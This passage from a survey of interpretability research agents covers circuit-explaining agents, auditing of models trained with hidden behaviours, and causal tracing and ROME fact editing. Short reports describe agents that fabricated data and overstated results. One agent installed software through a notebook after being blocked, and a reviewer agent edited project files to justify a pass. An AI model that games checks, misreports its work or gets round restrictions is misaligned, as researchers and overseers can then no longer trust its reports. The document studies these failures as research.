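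SAIA also found dependencies in widely used models. CLIP recognised teachers partly by their classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. A version of the YOLOv8 object detector for self-driving cars relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

SAIA's self-check catches some wrong conclusions, but it can't add a hypothesis that the backbone model never generates. SAIA's explanations were less accurate for unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds only when a man is wearing the apron. Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone's assumptions about the world limit which hypotheses it tests.

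## Language-model agents that explain circuit components

Unlike MAIA and SAIA, some agents that study language models can ablate and patch components to test what each one contributes to the output. One of these agents, HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), tests components of circuits that a search has already found. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduced HYVE and a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench.

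### One component, from observation to summary

HYVE receives a list of the circuit's components and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It studies one component at a time. To observe a component or test a hypothesis about it, HYVE writes a plan, turns the plan into Python code and runs the code on the model. Its other stages, such as proposing a hypothesis or writing the summary, produce only text.

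One benchmark model computes the running fraction of "x", as in the Tracr example. Its first MLP layer marks each "x", and head 1.2 averages the marks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone, HYVE explained the MLP layer in five steps:

1. It recorded the layer's output for "x", "a", "b" and "c". The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were within 0.07 of each other.
2. It hypothesised that the layer detects whether the current token is "x".
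3. It wrote a patching test that replaced the layer's output at an "x" with its output at another token, and then did the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, so each patch produced nearly the full change.
4. It judged that the result supported the hypothesis and moved on to the next component.
5. After testing every component, it labelled this one an "indicator" and described the whole task as computing the proportion of tokens so far that are "x".

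If a test contradicts the hypothesis or gives an ambiguous result, HYVE proposes a new hypothesis that takes into account what it has ruled out. It tries at most three hypotheses per component, with up to five attempts to run code for each observation or test. If no hypothesis passes, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, so its summary can include claims that failed their test.

HYVE correctly explained that head 1.2 computes the running fraction, but wrongly claimed that it attends mainly to positions with an "x". The head attends equally to all positions so far. If it attended only to the "x" positions in "xacx", it would average two marks of 1 and end with 1 instead of the correct 1/2. One of HYVE's plans for this head was to mean-ablate it and check whether the damage varied with the fraction. That test can show that the head matters, but not which positions it attends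 to.

### How often the explanations are right

AgenticInterpBench contains 84 circuits with 163 components, all from InterpBench models trained to follow known programs. Khan and colleagues used the programs to describe each component and give it one of five tags. Indicators detect a property, mappers transform each item separately, combiners merge several signals, aggregators summarise several positions, and routers move content between positions. They left out the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit because the language model behind an agent might have memorised the published answer.

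| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description score (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| API cost per circuit | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | self-hosted |

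GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the component and task descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores. These scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

A component's type makes its tag easier to guess, because every head in this benchmark is an aggregator or a router and every MLP layer has one of the other three tags. Labeling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. The description scores are more informative. Even the best backbones average only slightly above 0.5, the score for a partially correct description.

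Correct task descriptions are also weak evidence that an agent understands the circuit, because the examples alone can reveal the task. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with the same underlying language model and information as HYVE but without its workflow. Claude Code identified the task as often as HYVE did, about 77% of the time. It used causal interventions in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the model being studied in the other 4. HYVE did better on tags and component descriptions.

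The researchers also removed stages of HYVE to see how much each one contributes:

| Correct task descriptions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HYVE | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| No observation stage | 59% | 57% | 73% | 23% |
| No validation stage | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |

Both stages clearly helped Claude and Gemini, but the differences they made for GPT-5.4 were about as large as its variation between repeated runs. Validation made less difference to component descriptions. It raised Claude's score from 0.51 to 0.58 and GPT-5.4's from 0.45 to 0.46, so most of the score comes from the first hypothesis. Validation is still essential, because without it even a correct description is only a guess about what the component causes.

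### Sound plans and working code

Human raters checked the intermediate steps for 17 components. The first hypotheses from the three proprietary backbone models almost always followed from their observations, averaging 1.94 out of 2, but the problems arose later, during testing.

GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half its code runs failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests were often incomplete. Gemini ranked between them on both test design and running code, and it wrote the best task descriptions. Many of the coding errors were ordinary, such as wrong array shapes, misused helper functions and code that ignored the special token at the start of every sequence. Khan and colleagues think simpler tools could prevent many of these errors.

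An incomplete plan is harder to catch because the code can run without errors and still test the wrong claim. In a model that detects spam words, HYVE hypothesised that an MLP layer combines features from earlier tokens, but the layer actually checks each token separately. HYVE planned to ablate one neuron and patch the positions with spam words, which would not test the claim about earlier tokens. The raters agreed much less about whether plans were sound than about descriptions, so the ranking of backbones on this measure is tentative.

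### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark models are small and follow simple programs, so Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on Llama-3-8B, using ten components related to adding three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Five of these are heads in layers 15 and 16 that carry the numbers to the last token. The set also includes four later components. Removing any one of these four had almost no effect on accuracy, even though their outputs showed signals related to the answer when converted directly into token scores, a technique called the logit lens.

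| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark but did worst on this test, because it often treated a signal related to the answer as a cause of it. The test covered only ten components from one circuit, so the exact ranking means little, but the reversal suggests benchmark scores may not predict performance on naturally trained models.

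The revision loop worked well on head 16.1. Claude first hypothesised that this head is the main carrier of C. Ablating it did not reduce accuracy, so HYVE rejected the hypothesis and proposed that the head is a backup. It then removed the head together with two others that carry C, 15.3 and 15.31, and accuracy fell further than when only those two were removed. This matches the researchers' own measurements, in which ablating 16.1 lowered accuracy from 41% to 12% when the other two heads were suppressed. Ablating heads one at a time would have missed this head, just as it can miss the backup name movers in the IOI circuit.

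### Mechanist: from a topic to an intervention

HYVE needs a circuit to explain. Mechanist, an agent system from August 2026, starts from a research topic and chooses the behaviour, the experiments and the components itself. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a central program that runs four agents in turn:

- The hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, plus a much larger one covering other sciences, and proposes a hypothesis.
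- The experiment agent chooses the data, models and methods, then writes and runs the code.
- The verification agent traces reported results back to completed experiments and checks whether supported conclusions hold with other methods, datasets or models.
- The iteration agent decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment, with help from an independent review by GPT-5.4.

Each agent works in a separate context and passes on its proposals, plans, results or checks as files, so an interrupted run can resume from the last completed stage. The experiment agent has a library of 32 methods, including activation patching, ACDC and EAP-IG. Each method comes with code, instructions and a list of common failures.

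To test how reliably Mechanist runs experiments, researchers gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers but not the papers or their code. Human experts scored its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis between 83% and 92%, about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8. AI judges also ranked Mechanist first, but by a smaller margin. These scores measure the quality of the work, not how many of the 16 claims Mechanist confirmed. In one case, Mechanist used the method the experiment required, while Claude Code substituted another.

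### The belief-head experiment

In one case study, Mechanist, running on Claude Opus 4.7, investigated how models separate facts from people's beliefs. In one prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The right answer is New Jersey if the question is where the final really is, but Los Angeles if the question is where James thinks it is.

Mechanist first ranked attention heads by how sensitive the score of the right answer is to their weights. For each weight θ, it computed

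F(θ) = average of (∂ log P(right answer) / ∂θ)²

and combined these values within each head. It excluded heads that were also important for plain factual questions, then set the outputs of the remaining candidates to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing head L4.H1 (layer 4, head 1) cut accuracy on attributed beliefs, the questions about what James thinks, from 0.86 to 0.34. Accuracy on the questions about reality remained at 0.71. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 7.96 to 8.05. Zeroing random heads had little effect.

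This is good evidence that L4.H1 matters for these questions, but the explanation is less certain. Each test compares two answers, so guessing would give 0.50. An accuracy of 0.34 means the model usually chose the true fact over James's belief. Zeroing three other heads had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy on reality from 0.78 to 0.21 and raising accuracy on attributed beliefs to 1.00. Wang, Fang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate heads for the two kinds of belief question. A simpler possibility is that some heads promote remembered facts and others promote whatever the prompt states. Prompts that state a false answer without attributing it to anyone could help distinguish these explanations. Mean ablation would also be useful, because it preserves the head's constant output.

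Mechanist then used the heads to improve the model's answers. A small classifier identifies the type of question from the model's activations, and the program multiplies the outputs of the matching heads by a factor greater than 1. This happens while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. No single weight edit would have the same effect, because the factor changes from prompt to prompt.

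| Model | Gain from a hint in the prompt | Gain from amplifying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Pythia-1B | 3.1 points | 8.8 points |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

These gains are on held-out facts, and the intervention broke only 1.1% to 1.4% of previously correct answers. However, the largest gain was in Pythia-410M, the one Pythia model in which Mechanist had not cleanly located the heads. The intervention's success is therefore weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

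### Optimistic reports

An agent that runs its own experiments can also misreport them. In *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire describes several months of using such agents, which it found were biased towards optimism. When an agent could not fix a bug or obtain a dataset, it sometimes made up data to produce the expected figure. Agents also described an F1 score of 0.5 as meaningful signal, highlighted the one success among 100 inputs, and accepted an accuracy of 100% that came from a bug.

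Tests can show whether software works, but there is no equivalent for a research conclusion, so Goodfire uses a second AI model to criticise experiments during or after a run. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in code Claude Sonnet 4 had written. The critic models can also be wrong. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about using agents to evaluate this kind of research, warns of agents claiming ablation studies that do not match the code.

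Goodfire's most useful practical change was to let agents work in a notebook that keeps the model loaded between steps. An agent can then fix a small error without restarting a long program, and the code and results stay together for a person to review. HYVE, by contrast, runs each piece of code in a fresh process. A notebook also needs its own security, because agents blocked from installing software in the usual way have installed it through the notebook. Several agents working on one question can try different approaches or replicate a result, but people still have to check the results, and this checking has become the main bottleneck.

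### Explaining single features

Other agents explain one SAE feature or neuron at a time. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which finds features that respond differently to different groups of prompts, then tests and rewrites their explanations. For one feature in Gemma-2, a one-shot label mentioned technology and troubleshooting, and the agent's revised label added that the text is informal French.

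The overall results are less convincing because up to four of the agent's refined explanations competed against a single one-shot label. With four, a refined explanation would rank first 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good. Refined explanations ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to explain neurons with several meanings. The agent splits a broad explanation into separate conditions, groups similar ones and refines each group's explanation. Liu, Miao and colleagues measured how well the explanations predict activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Refinement raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. The agent receives such scores as feedback while it revises, so part of the gain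 may come from fitting explanations to the score.

This measure may not reflect how useful an explanation is. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that 38% of one-shot explanations for 50 Gemma-2 features failed manual inspection, often because they were too broad or too narrow. An agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model matched the scores of Delphi, a standard explanation tool, and human experts scored worse than both.

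### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Auditing is a more practical test of agents. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and check whether an agent finds it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an investigator agent could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the model's hidden goal in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and combining the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were key to these successes. However, the researchers had used the same model to develop the agent, so the rates may not apply to other models.

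Interpretability tools were less helpful in a broader test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours and gave an agent different sets of tools. A run counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which generated varied prompts and collected the model's responses, raised this to more than 50%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations had mixed results, but worked well in some cases, such as a model that opposed AI regulation. In one version of that model, the agent never found the behaviour through chat, but a list of active SAE features pointed to it.

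Agents did not always draw the right conclusion from a tool's evidence. They often used a good tool only five to ten times, followed misleading signals, or saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it as their target. An interpretability tool can therefore do well when tested alone and still not help the agent that uses it.

A newer backbone did not solve this problem in a related test from August 2026. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Versions of the agent that could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than the version that saw only the transcript. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never whether one caused the other. The agents could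 not change activations, so the result does not apply directly to agents such as HYVE that run ablation and patching tests.

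## Whether agents discover explanations or recall them

Agents such as HYVE run on language models that were probably trained on the papers about the best-known circuits. When such an agent explains a head correctly, it may have worked out what the head does, or it may be repeating a published answer. Khan and colleagues used synthetic circuits to reduce the risk of recall. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem directly, using circuits that researchers had already explained.

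### Six published circuits as an answer key

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones now outperform. It receives 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components in the circuit, and studies one component at a time. Its main tools are attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, lists a few possible explanations and requests new experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the components by their descriptions, without further experiments.

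In the first results, head 9.9, a name mover in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, attended strongly to the person who isn't giving anything. The agent then tried other verbs ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and promotes that name, which is close to the published description.

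The answer key came from earlier studies of six circuits:

| Model | Task | Heads | MLP layers | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-2 medium | Coloured objects | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| LLaMA-7B | Entity tracking | 64 | 0 | 4 |

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's answers with this key in three ways:

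- **Component descriptions:** GPT-5 reads the agent's description of a component and picks the published role that fits best. The score is the share of components for which it picks the right one.
- **Group descriptions:** GPT-5 does the same for the description of each group. If it picks "name mover" for a group of three heads and two of them are name movers, the group scores 2/3. The final score is the average over groups.
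- **Grouping:** This score needs no judge. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in whichever way gives the most matches, then counts the share of components in matching groups.

Parts of the answer key are easy to match. In the Greater-Than circuit, one group contains all the heads and the other contains all the MLP layers, so sorting components by type gives a perfect grouping. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 entries have the same role, so an agent would score 62.5% on component descriptions by giving every head that role.

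### Experiments did not raise the scores

The baseline was the same Claude model, but it could not run experiments. It received attention patterns, logit-lens results and patching results for ten prompts, with randomly chosen corrupted versions, and described each component in a single pass. It did about as well as the agent. Both often agreed with the published explanations, but not consistently.

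Choosing its own experiments may not help the agent, or the scores may not detect the benefit. Haklay and colleagues favour the second interpretation, because the agent can check whether an explanation holds for new verbs or for companies instead of people, and the baseline can't. A correct description gets the same credit whether or not anyone tested it. This is a fair criticism of the scores, but showing that the agent's explanations are better would take a different measure, such as how well they predict behaviour on new prompts.

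Karvonen and colleagues found no gain from tools for reading activations. They scored predictions against the measured effects of prompt edits, not against a written explanation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes getting clear gains from such tools as an open challenge for interpretability agents.

### Errors in the answer key

Some disagreements between the agent and the answer key may come from errors in the key. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, and the answer key based on that study lists head 2.6 as a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

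This doesn't settle what the head does in IOI sentences, and the two groups may also mean different things by "previous-token head". Tigges and colleagues included a head if it scored above 10% on a test for its role and if ablating it hurt performance. A head that attends to the previous token 42% of the time could pass a test like that, although most readers would expect a previous-token head to do so more often.

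The entity-tracking circuit gives broader evidence. Its prompts list the contents of several boxes and end with a phrase such as "Box F contains". The original study described 40 heads as "value fetchers" that attend to the correct object and copy it. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object on more than half of 500 prompts. Head 14.13 did so on 2%. For head 24.5, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first in 66% of cases.

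An agent that described these heads accurately could lose points for it, and one that repeated the published label would gain them.

### Recall and informed guessing

To test for memorisation, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude no tools or web access and asked it about the IOI circuit. It named all 16 heads in five of the six published classes and assigned them the right roles. It also wrongly listed two heads as duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, recalled parts of the circuit too, but with more mistakes.

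The agent's reports gave little sign of this knowledge. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. In one exception, the single-pass baseline described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Neither system matched the published roles perfectly, even though the model could recite most of them. A researcher who looked only at the scores and explanations could easily have missed the problem.

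Claude can also guess an answer it doesn't remember. Each time it was asked about the entity-tracking circuit, it said it didn't know the published findings. It still proposed that early heads link each object to its box and that late heads find the right box and copy the object, which is broadly what the original study found. But it placed retrieval in layers 8 to 11, while the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. However, the agent is told which heads to explain, so it only has to guess their roles. With three or four plausible roles per task, it can often be right without learning anything from an experiment.

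### Scrambled results

If the agent only recalls answers, corrupting its experimental results should make little difference. Haklay and colleagues tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small by mixing each result with a randomly reordered copy of itself:

(1 − α) × original result + α × reordered result

At α = 0 the agent receives the true result, and at α = 1 it receives only the scrambled one. Both the agent and the single-pass baseline did almost as well as before at low noise levels, but their scores fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. The pattern was similar in repeated runs with different prompts and noise.

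The good performance at lower levels is not strong evidence of memorisation, because much of the original signal remains. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and every other token almost none. At α = 0.6, "Mary" keeps 0.36 and a random token gets 0.54. The random token will probably be different on the next prompt, but the correct name will still stand out, so a model that compares several prompts can find the pattern.

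The fall of more than 0.7 is better evidence that the agent did not rely on memory alone. The agent knew the head's number and saw ordinary IOI prompts, which should have been enough to recall the head's role.

The agent may still have used its memory to interpret the evidence. Knowing that IOI circuits contain name movers and S-inhibition heads makes such a circuit much easier to recognise from a few attention patterns. The agent is also instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so scrambled results could lead it away from an answer it would otherwise have recalled. The test therefore shows that bad evidence can make the agent's answers worse, but not that the agent could have found the right answers without prior knowledge. It also covers only one circuit.

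A sharper test would give agents evidence that clearly points to a different answer. Zhang and Li (2026) ran such a test in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, using 18 questions about single-cell biology. They gave agents the original data, data with the relevant evidence removed, and data altered to support a different answer. Agents running on three newer Claude models were right 95% of the time with the original data, but also 83% of the time with no data. In just 41% of cases, the agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was missing and followed the evidence when it was reversed. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but still chose it as "the only option left".

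Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, agents followed the reversed evidence 93% of the time, up from 58% with the real names. The percentages may not carry over to circuits, partly because these agents had to choose from a fixed list of answers, but the method would. A researcher could hide the head numbers, or return the results for head 4.11 when the agent asks about 9.9. If the results are swapped, an agent that relies on evidence should describe a previous-token head.

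### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output.

A head's query and key weights (QK) determine where it attends, and its value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes. The test swaps each pair of weights separately and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q) / 2, this is

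JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is the average of the square roots for the two swaps:

distance(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

Suppose the model can output only "Mary" or "John" and normally gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the QK weights changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, so √JSD is 0.32. Swapping the OV weights changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, so √JSD is 0.10. The distance between the heads is 0.21.

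The researchers measured the distance between every pair of heads on 40 prompts per task, then used silhouette scores to rate the groups. A head's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. If *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

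The table gives average silhouette scores, with the best run in brackets for the two Claude systems. It leaves out Greater-Than, whose heads all belong to one group.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
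| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

Both systems' groups score better than random ones, so they capture something about how the heads behave. But even the published groups score no higher than 0.21, and those for coloured objects score almost zero. Either the published grouping for coloured objects is poor or the distance measure misses what its heads have in common, and the test can't show which.

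Groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published ones. The rank correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other tasks, but only 0.03 for Pythia-160M. Four of the seven published groups in Pythia-160M contain a single head, so there is little similarity within groups to measure.

The swap test covers only attention heads. It scores the groups without checking their descriptions, so a false explanation does not lower a well-chosen group's score. If backup heads compensate for a swap, two heads with different functions could look interchangeable. The test also does not distinguish discovery from recall, because an agent that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21, far above the experimenting agent's average. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

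### Rerunning the research

Another approach is to check whether an agent's conclusions follow from its own experiments. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, a reviewer based on Claude Code that reads a study's plan and report and also runs its code. It checks three things:

- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
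- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and whether a new session, without access to the report, gets the same results.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for at least one example on another model or on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an AI agent replicated known results such as the IOI circuit. In another ten, an agent studied open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These rates are high partly because a project passed a check only if it passed in all three of the reviewer's runs.

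The replication of the IOI circuit is the clearest case of a conclusion that didn't come from the evidence. The research agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the expected circuit, but the circuit it had found kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so it slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the published result. The report could have scored highly if it had been compared with the answer key.

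Agents also made unsupported claims about open questions, so memory can't explain all of them. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, ablating the supposedly important circuit had only 73% as much effect as ablating random components.

Human experts used the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 more. Its judgments matched the experts' on more than 80% of checks, compared with about 45% on average for versions that could not run the code or could read only the report. It took less than half an hour for most agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones, while the experts needed 2.2 hours on average. The experts noticed some problems it missed. For example, one report presented an effect of +0.13 as general, although it had been measured on only one task.

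The experts who rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 were three of the study's own authors, and only one of them judged each project. MechEvalAgent also has some of the faults it is meant to catch. It tended to avoid negative verdicts, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, until the researchers restricted its access.

A successful rerun can't fully rule out recall. The same model carried out the original research and the replication, so it may have recalled the same famous circuits both times. One check is to look for information from outside the project, but Claude didn't mention the IOI paper, which suggests that such recall can be hard to spot.

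## Whether finding a component tells you where to edit

Even a well-tested explanation of a component doesn't settle which weights someone should edit to change the model's behaviour. The obvious choice is the weights of the components that matter for that behaviour. Researchers who edit facts in language models have tested this assumption in the most detail, using edits designed by people.

### Causal tracing and ROME

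In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". They then restore the clean activation at one layer and token position. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that activation matters.

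Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

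They tested this idea by rewriting facts in a single MLP layer, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP layer has two weight matrices. ROME treats the input to the second matrix, W, as a key that identifies the subject, and the output as a value that carries facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, W must return a new value *v* for the Space Needle's key *k*. ROME gets *k* by averaging the key over 50 short random contexts. It finds *v* by gradient descent, looking for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". It then computes the new matrix directly:

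Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − W*k*) / ((C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

C records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction of the key space, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Here is an invented example with two-number keys and values:

```
W = [1 0]    C = [1 0]    k = [1]    v = [3]
    [0 1]        [0 4]        [2]        [0]
```

1. C⁻¹*k* is (1, 0.5), and its dot product with *k* is 1 + 1 = 2.
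2. The old matrix returns W*k* = (1, 2), so Λ = ((3, 0) − (1, 2)) / 2 = (1, −1).
3. Multiplying Λ by (1, 0.5) gives the change to W:

```
change = [ 1  0.5]    new W = [ 2  0.5]
         [-1 -0.5]            [-1  0.5]
```

The new matrix returns (3, 0) for *k*, as intended. The change has rank one because both of its rows are multiples of (1, 0.5). A key of (1, −2) still returns (1, −2), but most other keys return something different. For instance, the output for (0, 1) changes by (0.5, −0.5). Without C it would have changed by (0.8, −0.8), so C reduces the edit's effect on directions that ordinary text uses often. C can't prevent the edit from affecting a subject whose key closely resembles the edited one.

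On CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert, ROME made GPT-2 XL assign a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one 100% of the time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, the model gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited prompts but lowered the score for similar subjects to 40.4%.

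*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to thousands of facts. The new method, MEMIT, solves for all the new keys and values together and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters). GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time after 10,000 MEMIT edits, but only 21.0% of the time after 10,000 ROME edits applied one after another. The ROME edits also reduced its accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0% to 0.9%.

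### Tracing did not predict the best layer

On average, ROME worked best at roughly the layers and token that causal tracing had picked out. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had understood where facts are stored. But an average can hide mismatches for individual facts, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the match for each fact separately.

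"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, the study measured the causal tracing effect at every layer, then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine layers, one at a time. The main score was the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

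The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit with ROME explained 94.7% of the variance in success on its own, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, yet the edits still worked.

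One weakness of this comparison is that ROME almost always succeeded. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' wider tests make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. They tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning as well as ROME, and they added four other goals:

- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
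- **Fact erasure:** lower the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact amplification:** raise the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact forcing:** make the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy.

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2%. The clearest positive relationship between tracing effect and edit success was for fact forcing, which has little practical use but reproduces the conditions of causal tracing. The main result also held with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other measures of edit success, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

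Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to. Since all layers add to the same residual stream, an edit to one layer may override what others contribute. But they acknowledge that later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the stream. They also think that tracing finds where a running model carries a fact, which need not be the best place to change it.

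Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) offer a more mechanistic explanation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* An intervention can change the output through a "dormant" pathway, which could affect the answer but which the model doesn't normally use to produce it. They link this effect to rank-one fact edits. An edit could therefore succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the original fact.

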